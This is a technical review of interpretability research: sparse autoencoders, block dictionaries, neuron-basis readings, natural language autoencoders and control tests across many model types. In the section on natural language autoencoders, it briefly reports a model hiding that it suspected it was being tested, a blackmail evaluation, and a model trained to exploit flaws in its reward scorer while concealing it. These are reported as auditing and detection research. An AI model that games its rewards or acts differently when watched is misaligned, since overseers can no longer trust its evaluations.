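A block has three coordinates, so 20.4 blocks contain about 61 numbers, more than the 36 SAE latents. By that count, SAEs were more compact in all three cases, and they also transferred much better for image edits. Blocks did better when the researchers changed the object's name and let the robot complete the task. The robot put the substitute object in the basket in 93% of 60 trials with blocks and 75% with SAE latents.

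Blocks also helped identify training data. One was active when the robot recovered from a failed grasp, so the researchers removed the training signal from the 1.38% of tokens that overlapped with such moments. When they then forced the gripper shut, the retrained robot took four to eight times as long to reopen it, depending on which of the paper's two sets of figures is used. It still completed all 20 ordinary trials. This application is useful, but the researchers compared it with other ways of selecting data, not with an SAE.

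None of this directly tests the trajectory idea. The block-sparse featurizer also treats each activation as a separate sample, so its successes are evidence for multi-dimensional features but not for a model of how they change over time.

### Proteins, genomes and cells

SAE latents in protein models can be checked against unusually good labels. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on ESM-2, a transformer that reads a protein as a string of amino acids, and found latents that match known binding sites and structural motifs. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams and colleagues (2025) found that some latents in the same model are general while others are specific to one protein family. Agreement with biologists' labels is fairly strong evidence that single latents can be meaningful outside language. It is less informative about properties that vary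 continuously, because an annotation such as "binding site" is either present or absent.

Pearce, Simon and colleagues (2025) found that the genome model Evo 2 arranges species on a curved manifold, where distance along the surface reflects evolutionary distance (*Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2*). An SAE might split this surface into latents for separate groups of species.

In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) looked for curved structure in scGPT and Geneformer, two models of gene activity in single cells. An AI system proposed and tested 141 hypotheses over 52 rounds, using earlier results to choose later hypotheses. The study averaged each gene's activations over many cells and examined how the averages were arranged, without training SAEs.

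Genes formed loops in scGPT's embeddings more often than they did when Kendiukhov shuffled the embedding values between genes. This held in 11 of the model's 12 layers for lung tissue and in all 12 for two other datasets. No layer passed a stricter comparison that rewired the links between neighbouring genes but kept each gene's number of links. The loops therefore depend on exactly which genes are neighbours, so they are weak evidence for a global shape.

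Distances along the curved arrangement were slightly better than straight-line distances at identifying pairs of genes that regulate each other, by 0.013 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of the 111 hypotheses that fitted one of nine topics, about 27 passed their main control and fewer than 15 passed the strictest one. The reliable results were concentrated in immune tissue. An adaptive search over this many hypotheses will also produce some positives by chance.

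The two models agreed on the overall arrangement of genes, with an average correlation of 0.80 after alignment. But averaging over cells removes the variation between cells that an SAE trained on individual activations would have to capture, so these results don't show how well an SAE would work.

### Evidence by type of model

The table includes the models from earlier sections for comparison. "Strain" means evidence that single directions miss something or describe it awkwardly.

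| Model type | Object decomposed | Evidence for single directions | Evidence of strain | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer language models | One token's activation | Many interpretable latents, some of which steer the output | Curved concepts, and context that persists across tokens | Strong that SAEs are useful and that some concepts are curved |
| Image models | Activation of a patch or a whole image | Latents match classes and parts of objects | Single blocks capture curve orientation that SAEs divide among atoms | Moderate |
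| Recurrent and state-space models | Residual stream or matrix state | Mamba's latents resemble a transformer's | Learned writes fail in several models, and small GRUs store position as scale | Moderate for the residual stream, weak for the state |
| Diffusion language models | Activation of a masked or visible position at one step | Interpretable latents that steer the text | Active latents change between steps | Weak, from one study of two models |
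| Robot controllers | One token's activation or an average over tokens | Single latents change movement and choice of object | Accurate reconstructions can stop OpenVLA from working, and blocks sometimes steer better | Moderate for steering, weak for a special trajectory featurizer |
| Protein models | One amino acid's activation | Latents match binding sites and motifs | Little direct evidence | Moderate for labelled features |
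| Genome models | Activations for a species' DNA | Not tested by the study of the evolutionary tree | Species lie on a curved manifold | Weak |
| Single-cell models | A gene's activation averaged over cells | Not tested by the screening study | Loops and a small advantage for curved distances | Weak |

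## Rival views: stable directions, readable neurons and explanations in words

Features may be directions, as SAEs assume, but SAEs may miss some of them in real networks because the dictionaries are too small or use too few latents per input. Other researchers do without a dictionary and either read the network's own neurons or train a language model to describe activations in words.

### Atomic features

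Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis and work out what SAEs should find if it is true. Their postulate is that a network has M fixed directions, the columns of a matrix A, such that for every input x the activation f(x) is

f(x) = Az(x)

The code z(x) has no negative entries and at most K nonzero ones. The directions must also satisfy ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ above zero and every v with at most 2K nonzero entries, so two different codes can't produce the same activation. If they did, their difference v would have at most 2K nonzero entries and Av would be zero, so v would have to be zero too. Peng and colleagues call the entries of z(x) atomic features. These features belong to the network, and an SAE's own atoms may not match them.

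If every combination of K features occurs with sufficiently varied strengths, the dictionary is unique in a fairly strong sense. No other dictionary can reproduce the activations exactly with fewer than K entries per input, and a smaller dictionary needs at least 2K entries on some inputs. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins one word for the pair. The word saves space until the person wants to mention a tree alone, which takes two words, "sidewalk-tree" and "no sidewalk".

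Real SAEs have fewer latents than M and reconstruct activations only approximately. The recovery principle covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features rarer than the m-th most common. An SAE with m latents, the right sparsity and close to the lowest possible error recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant. T(m) shrinks as m grows, so larger SAEs recover the common features first and then progressively rarer ones. The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows only as the square root of m. Ignoring the constant, that is 64 features for an SAE with 4,096 latents and 362 for one with 131,072. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more than the theorem promises.

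The theory makes three predictions:

1. Many features in a small SAE reappear in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
2. SAEs trained on different data share the features that are common in both datasets.
3. Large enough SAEs recover both a broad feature and the narrower features under it.

The third goes against the usual view that a broad latent splits into narrower ones as the dictionary grows and is then lost.

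Peng and colleagues tested the predictions with TopK SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into embeddings, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. About 70% of the atoms in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match (a cosine of at least 0.7) in each of the five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their atoms, while principal components fitted to those datasets shared at most 15%, and usually almost none.

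To test the third prediction, the researchers used labelled hierarchies of letter prefixes, places and species. Average F1 was highest at the two largest sizes for every level of each hierarchy. The latent for the prefix "a" got worse as the SAE grew and then recovered. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example about pets. With one latent for pets, an SAE learns a general pet direction. With two, it does best by learning "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single latent covers all pets. With three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately. They call the mixed directions molecules. One such latent in a small SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which had separate latents in the largest SAE.

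However, the number of active latents also rose with size, from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the two largest. When the researchers gave the smaller SAEs more active latents, the dip for "a" disappeared. The split therefore seems to come mainly from allowing too few active latents, as they acknowledge, and it provides little evidence about dictionary size. The first prediction has stronger support because it also held when every SAE used 128 active latents.

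Peng and colleagues also argue that curved concepts are compatible with atomic features. For example, if two perpendicular features have strengths cos θ and sin θ, the activations trace a quarter circle as θ goes from 0° to 90°, even though each feature is a single direction. In their SAEs, small sets of latents reproduced the arrangement of dates and colours.

This shows that directions can describe a curve exactly, but not which description an SAE will find. The recovery theorem assumes that the active features take every combination of strengths with some minimum probability. On the quarter circle, one strength determines the other, so the theorem doesn't apply. An SAE could learn the two perpendicular directions or ten directions spaced along the arc, and Bhalla and colleagues' account of shattering concerns which of these it learns. The tests covered only embeddings of whole texts, and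 Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as the natural next place to look.

### Why separate training runs disagree

The best-known evidence against a unique set of features comes from Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, matching encoder vectors and decoder vectors separately. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

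Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared only 30% of them, and two trained on Pythia-160M, each with 32,768, shared 42%. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of one run's latents appeared in none of the others. Many of these were interpretable, so a single run misses features that a researcher would want to know about. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

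Some of this is consistent with atomic features, including a lower percentage in a larger SAE. Under the recovery principle, as the dictionary grows, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered rises but their share of the dictionary falls. In the 1/i² example, the share falls from 1.6% of 4,096 latents to 0.3% of 131,072. Even 30% of the Llama dictionary is about 39,000 latents.

Other details fit the theory less well. The latents that were active most often tended to recur in every run, as the theory predicts, but a significant number of unmatched latents were active more often than the shared ones. Increasing the number of latents active per input also reduced the overlap between runs. If SAEs miss atomic features because they use too few latents per input, the overlap should have increased, unless these SAEs were already using too many.

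A third view is that the structure is real but can be described by more than one set of atoms. Paulo and Belrose suggest that if some features are nonlinear, SAEs trained with different seeds may find different ways of "linearizing" them. Two SAEs could, for example, cover the same curve with atoms at different places, and neither would be more correct. In support of this view, Bhalla and colleagues found that different SAEs laid out a manifold in nearly the same way, although their atoms differed.

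A cosine threshold of 0.7 is a poor test of whether two SAEs tile the same feature space differently. Suppose one SAE covers a circle with 12 atoms spaced 30° apart and another uses the same arrangement rotated by 15°. Every atom then has a counterpart with a cosine of 0.97, so the test counts all of them as shared. Different tilings of a simple circle therefore can't account for many unmatched latents, and a high match rate doesn't rule such tilings out. In more dimensions, different tilings can fall below the threshold. If one SAE has atoms pointing both ways along six perpendicular axes, an atom in the other SAE that is equally far from all six axes has a cosine of only 0.41 with its nearest counterpart.

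The accounts make different predictions about what should stay the same from one run to the next:

| What to compare between runs | Atomic features | Tilings of manifolds | No preferred decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single latents, with a strict threshold | A growing number match as SAEs get larger | Few match within a manifold | Few match |
| The subspace that related latents span | Stays the same | Stays the same | Can change |
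| Where one latent takes over from another along a continuous concept | Stays the same | Shifts | Shifts |

A fairly direct test would be to train several SAEs at each of several sizes and compare how they divide a concept with known values, such as colour. If every run divided the colours at the same points, that would favour atomic features. If the runs found the same subspace but divided it differently, that would favour tilings. Weekdays would be a bad choice because Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that they are seven separate states, which every run could find even if other concepts were continuous.

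The evidence is mixed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which subspaces reproduced across seeds but single features did not, which is what tilings would produce. Peng and colleagues' persistent atoms are evidence for fixed features, at least for common concepts. Both views could be right about different concepts in the same network.

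Li tested whether matched latents do the same thing. Li removed a latent's contribution from a layer of an image encoder (DINOv2 or SigLIP), and separately removed the contribution of its match in an SAE trained from another seed. The pair passed if the two changes in the encoder's output differed by no more than half the size of the first change. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12–70% of pairs passed. None passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

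A good part of what SAEs find survives retraining, but how much varies widely. These SAEs also used many latents at once. At one DINOv2 layer, 552 were active per token, which is hardly sparse for activations with 768 dimensions.

### Features shared across models

If networks use a common set of features, SAEs trained on different networks should find it. Peng and colleagues compared their largest SAEs on the two embedding models and found about 11,000 latents, or 8%, whose activity matched with a correlation of at least 0.7. Some of the shared latents were very specific, such as one for astragalus and milkvetch plants. Chance is unlikely to explain this overlap, but both SAEs were trained on the same texts, so it is unclear how much of it comes from the models.

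Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for a weaker kind of agreement. Even if two SAEs learn different latents, the latents might be arranged in similar ways. They paired each latent in one model with the latent in another whose activity correlated with it most closely. They then compared the arrangements of the paired atoms with two measures:

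- Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main directions of variation in each set of atoms, then looks for linear combinations that correlate between the sets.
- Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distance between every two atoms within each model and checks whether pairs that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

Neither measure requires corresponding atoms to point the same way, since each model has its own coordinates. In the middle layers of several pairs of models, similarity was high compared with random pairings. Groups of latents for a single subject, such as emotions, were also similar across models.

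However, the method selects for agreement. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs of latents that responded most strongly to punctuation, padding and similar tokens, and kept only pairs that shared at least one of their top five tokens. This raised the scores considerably. The results therefore describe latents that have a counterpart and provide little evidence about the rest. All the models were transformers, and most model pairs came from the same family, such as Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

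Finding similar arrangements in two SAEs also doesn't show whether the underlying features are directions or manifolds. The SAEs would score well on RSA if each covered the circle of months with its own atoms, or if both had found twelve genuine atomic features. Lan and colleagues say they don't measure whether SAEs find a model's true features.

Thasarathan and colleagues developed universal SAEs, which are trained jointly on several vision models so that a single code has to serve all of them. As Li points out, this aligns the models' concepts by construction. A shared latent is therefore weak evidence that the models share a concept. A more informative test is to compute a code from one model's activations, use it to reconstruct a second model's activations for new images, and compare the error with that of an SAE trained on the second model alone. The difference would roughly measure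 what the shared code leaves out.

Sharing a dictionary between networks doesn't make it fit their geometry, though. A joint SAE with ReLU latents would have the same trouble in every model with a concept that lies in the middle of a line in activation space.

### Reading the network's own neurons

A more radical proposal is to stop looking for a better dictionary. Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers who described the curve detectors in InceptionV1, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition in that network, which seemed to show neurons mixing unrelated concepts.

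In one famous circuit, a car feature seemed to spread over several neurons for dogs. Researchers took this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of unrelated neurons, for later layers to extract. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that nobody seems to have published a second circuit of this kind.

The other evidence was InceptionV1's last layer, where almost no neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design. Cammarata changed the architecture to help deep layers learn, keeping the size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had neurons for many kinds of car, rather than the combinations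 of unrelated concepts that superposition would suggest.

This is a striking result for image models. But if a change of design can make an unreadable layer readable, then how well a given set of units suits a network depends on the network's architecture.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity. He argues that most of the remaining mixtures come from neurons that branch out to related things as they learn. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He describes the figures as preliminary and says they depend on how one counts weak activations and defines a single job.

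The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each feedforward layer in such a model consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures its prediction error, by 2.9%.

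They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. A judge model using these descriptions could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, which is rarely on the same subject. In two harder tests, activity simulated from a description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron, and the agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

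Arora, Wu and colleagues also found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAEs do. They found that about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a grammar task.

Part of the disagreement may come from looking at what activates a neuron rather than what it adds to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for both a password-cracking program and a book of the Bible. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, so it looks like a mixture only when judged by what activates it. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability,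 Part 2*, they report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

The most detailed criticism is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It repeats the pruning test on 23 open models and measures how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation of one prediction that involves hundreds of thousands of neurons is not readable, even if each neuron is.

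The 92.2% figure also leaves out the shared expert, the part of the layer that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. When inneratom-ai included it, the Tigges rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a simple clustering method, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group had not run this check on the model Goodfire used. The inneratom-ai study also counts neurons without testing whether they are readable, so it doesn't address the 90% estimate.

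The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) calls for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, since people most need explanations in these cases. *NeuronScope* (2026), which uses several AI agents to explain neurons, found mixed meanings that simpler automated explanations had missed. The disagreement with Tigges and colleagues is partly about definitions, because they also allow a neuron to have a few separate roles.

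None of this work solves the problem of curved concepts. The curve detectors in InceptionV1 can be read individually, but a single block describes the whole family more compactly. A neuron basis also exists only inside feedforward layers. The residual stream and the matrix states of recurrent models have no such units, so decomposing them still requires choosing a dictionary.

### Descriptions in words

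*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary of features with text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two modules, both of which start as copies of the language model under study. The activation verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The activation reconstructor is trained to reproduce the activation from that description alone. It consists of the model's layers up to the one the activation came from, followed by a learned linear map and offset.

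If h is the activation and t the description, training tries to minimise the average of

‖h − R(t)‖²

where R is the reconstructor. This is the same squared error that an SAE minimises, with a paragraph in place of the sparse code. Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of text snippets that list what a language model would need to keep in mind at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. At this point, the NLA explains about 30–40% of the variance.
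2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning rewards it for those that lead to a close reconstruction. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far. Explained variance rises to 60–80%.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two modules could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. However, when they skipped the first stage in early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text.

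Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions showed that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied, which led the researchers to look for faulty training examples. They found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

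NLAs also detected signs that the model suspected it was being tested without saying so. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10, the model never mentioned such a suspicion. But in a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected less suspicion than the model expressed openly. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long transcript, and the NLA detected no suspicion even at tokens next to the open statements.

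The most direct comparison with SAEs used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents had to find the cause of the model's habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Agents with an NLA could do this without seeing the training data, but SAEs didn't reliably help. The SAE had a latent for the chocolate habit but none for the idea behind the habits.

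The comparison isn't quite even, because the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, which already contained what that model had learned, while the SAE was trained from scratch on generic text. The results also depended on the layer. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not their common cause.

NLAs also generate false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text never mentioned. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims didn't fall during training. A plausible description is weak evidence in any case, because several methods, including SAEs, produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*).

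The researchers therefore checked some descriptions by changing them. According to one description, Claude was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse, converted both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude stopped writing "rabbit" and ended with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

An NLA avoids the geometric assumptions that cause trouble for SAEs. It doesn't need concepts to be directions, it has no flat boundaries, and it can in principle read information that the model stores nonlinearly. But it relies on the model being able to put the content of an activation into words, and Anthropic's own later work suggests that this is a serious restriction. According to the summary in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* feed, a July 2026 paper found that Claude can report on only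 a small set of its representations, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing.

The summaries from the first stage also shape what the verbalizer describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they didn't study this bias carefully. They scale every activation to the same length, so an NLA can't report anything that depends on an activation's overall size. The squared error favours whatever accounts for most of the variance, as it does in an SAE. And because the verbalizer is a large language model, it has much more capacity than a linear probe to infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

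A description also can't show how concepts are laid out. A researcher could learn from an NLA that Claude is tracking a line's length, but not that the counts lie on a twisting curve or that an attention head rotates it. NLAs also require a lot of computation. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took 1.5 days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and describing every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

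An NLA works on fewer architectures than an SAE, because it needs a model that can write about its own activations. A protein model or an image encoder such as DINOv2 can't do that, and a recurrent model's matrix state would need converting before it could replace a token's embedding.

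## How to test which dictionary fits a model

Researchers usually compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations with a given number of active latents. This doesn't work for dictionaries of different shapes, because any added flexibility improves reconstruction. Fel and colleagues found that the variance their dictionaries explained in DINOv3 rose with the number of blocks, the number of active blocks and the number of atoms per block. At the extreme, a single block of 768 atoms covers DINOv3's whole activation space, so it reconstructs every activation perfectly, but it is active on every input and explains nothing. A fair comparison therefore has to penalize each dictionary for its flexibility.

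### Counting bits

One way to do this is to treat a dictionary as a compression scheme. Suppose someone has to send a large set of activations to a colleague who needs them to a fixed accuracy. Under the minimum description length principle, the best dictionary is the one that takes the fewest bits. Fel and colleagues divide the cost of an activation into four parts:

1. Support, or which k of the G blocks are active. This costs log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from G.
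2. Values, or the coordinates within the active blocks. A coordinate with variance σ² costs about ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits, where δ is the squared error the colleague will accept. If σ² is 16 times δ, that is 2 bits, and if σ² is below δ, it is nothing.
3. Residual, or what the dictionary missed. The same formula gives the cost of each direction in which the error varies.
4. Dictionary, or the atoms themselves. The sender transmits these once, so N activations share the cost.

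Encoding the dictionary usually takes few bits per activation. A dictionary of 1,000 blocks of three atoms in 768 dimensions, shared among 100 million activations, adds about 0.3 bits to each.

Blocks can save the most bits in the support, which records which blocks or atoms are active. There are about 41 billion ways to choose 4 three-dimensional blocks from 1,000, so identifying the active ones takes about 35 bits. With the same 3,000 atoms and 12 active numbers, a standard SAE needs about 110 bits because each active atom is identified separately. Blocks have this advantage only if concepts need three dimensions. If one direction per concept were enough, the SAE could use 4 atoms out of 3,000, identifying them would take about 42 bits, and most of the difference would disappear.

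### The cheapest blocks for DINOv3

The required accuracy has to be set using evidence from outside the calculation. Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and passed them to fixed linear classifiers. Classification and segmentation performance barely fell until rounding had removed about 20% of the variance. Depth estimation was more sensitive and needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. The main comparison therefore allows an error of 20%.

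The researchers trained 288 dictionaries with blocks of 1 to 32 atoms. The Grassmannian design keeps the atoms in a block at right angles. With this design, blocks of two to four atoms gave the shortest descriptions, and the best block size fell as the number of blocks grew. These dictionaries needed fewer bits than an SAE at every setting.

However, each comparison held the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed. A dictionary with blocks of three therefore had three times as many atoms as the SAE, but both needed the same number of bits to record which blocks or SAE atoms were active. The measured advantage came from a smaller residual, not from the 75-bit saving in the example above. A stricter comparison would give the SAE as many atoms and active coefficients as the block dictionary.

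The best block size also depends on the design. For the vanilla version, whose atoms can overlap, it was between one and three atoms, and a block of one atom is an SAE latent. The minima were shallow, and Fel and colleagues trust the general direction of the effect more than any particular block size.

A more basic objection is that the answer depends on the coding scheme. The support formula treats every combination of atoms as equally likely. If three SAE atoms always switched on together, a better code would use a single label for the group. Listing 1,000 such groups would take about 19,000 bits, which is negligible when spread over millions of activations, and the SAE's support would then take 35 bits to describe instead of 110. Blocks would still be useful, since a code that uses these groups in effect turns the SAE into a block dictionary. But a long description may be due to a poor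 code instead of a poor set of atoms.

The formula for values has a similar problem with curves. It counts two coordinates when a concept lies on a circle, although one angle would identify the point. It also depends on the atoms' lengths. In the vanilla design, the atoms in a block share a limited total length, so larger blocks have shorter atoms and larger coordinates, which take more bits to send. This may partly explain why smaller blocks did best in that design.

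### Dictionaries with random parts

A short description still doesn't show that training found anything meaningful. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by comparing ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had random parts. They used three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, atoms stay at their random starting directions, and only the encoder learns.
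- In the soft-frozen decoder, atoms can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when latents are active stay random, while the thresholds and atoms learn.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single best latent for a concept, such as a profession or a programming language. Guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping latents can change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language.

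| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. These scores measure how accurately a language model can use a latent's description to predict which passages activate it.

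Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is only partly true. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is not fully random, because its atoms can still learn a good deal. An atom that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can gain a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to it, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner test, and it did much worse on editing.

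On probing, a dictionary with random atoms scored 0.69, against 0.72 for a trained one. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, so choosing the best match favors larger dictionaries. Editing scores can also be uninformative, because they may barely differ between methods. At layer 19 of Gemma, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and every baseline scored between 0.49 and 0.51.

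Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true directions they knew. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs with the same number of latents as directions. When some directions were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. However, TopK found 43% of the directions, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs (which learn nested dictionaries of increasing size) found only 7–9%. Almost all of those were common ones, as Peng and colleagues' theory of atomic features predicts.

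When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, so the problem was solvable. BatchTopK found three out of 3,200 but still explained about two thirds of the variance, so reconstruction did not reveal this failure.

### Networks with random weights

Another control randomises the network instead of the SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on random transformers can get interpretability scores close to those for trained ones, and considers two explanations. The text may already have the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to find, and a random network may largely preserve it, or the random network may strengthen that structure or even create it. As an example of the first, a random network still gives each word its own embedding, so a latent that responds to "Tuesday" would be easy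 to find and describe. A high interpretability score therefore shows that a latent follows something recognisable in the text, but not that the network learned to represent it.

Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on a trained network and a randomised one, then testing whether the results differ by more than chance would produce. Resetting only one block of layers instead could show whether a feature depends on what those layers learned, and partly trained versions could show when the feature appeared. Rotating the activations at random would be a useful check on claims about neurons. A rotation removes whatever was special about individual neurons but preserves all distances and angles, so an SAE can adapt to it.

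Description length also needs a random-network control. If text is compressible in a particular way, a block dictionary could give short descriptions of a random network's activations too. The useful measure is how much more a dictionary shortens the description of the trained network's activations than of the random network's.

### What each latent does to the output

None of these scores shows whether a latent has a consistent effect. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this on three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed a latent from the SAE's reconstruction in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the logits of all possible next tokens changed each time. Each latent therefore had a cloud of effects, which they classified by shape:

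- A ray means that the effects nearly always point the same way.
- An axis means that they lie along one line but can point either way.
- A mixture means that they fall into several groups, each with its own direction.
- A low-dimensional effect varies within a few dimensions, or varies around its average in a few dimensions.
- A diffuse effect has no simple shape.

If a latent reliably controls one concept, its effects should form a ray. To look for such latents, the researchers selected those that help change a city's country in the editing test. The table leaves out latents with fewer than eight usable contexts.

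| SAE | Latents tested | Ray | Axis or mixture | Low-dimensional | Diffuse or no clear shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 12 | 1,078 | 6,620 |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 11 | 424 | 718 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 3 | 530 | 1,211 |

Rays made up about 0.2% of the latents tested, but the selection was very broad. For the ReLU SAE, it initially included 12,900 latents, about a fifth of the dictionary, and so many are unlikely to be mainly about countries. The classification also ignores effect size, so a latent with tiny, erratic effects counts as much as an important one.

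Hoang and colleagues also studied latents that were active on at least 90% of the prompts in a task such as copying a word or applying an invented rule. Removing nine of these latents from the TopK SAE reduced accuracy on one task from 100% to 18%, whereas removing nine similarly active latents left it at 94% on average. Yet of the 239 latents selected across all tasks and SAEs, only three had ray-shaped effects and three had low-dimensional effects.

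This makes sense for a latent that helps with copying, because it has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Such a latent can have a clear function without pushing the output in a fixed direction. The result is also consistent with the linear representation hypothesis, because removing a latent always changes the activation along the same direction, even though later layers process that change differently in each context.

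Researchers could use the method to compare dictionaries of different shapes by removing whole blocks instead of individual latents. The evidence so far comes from one layer of one model.

### Describing the data instead of the model

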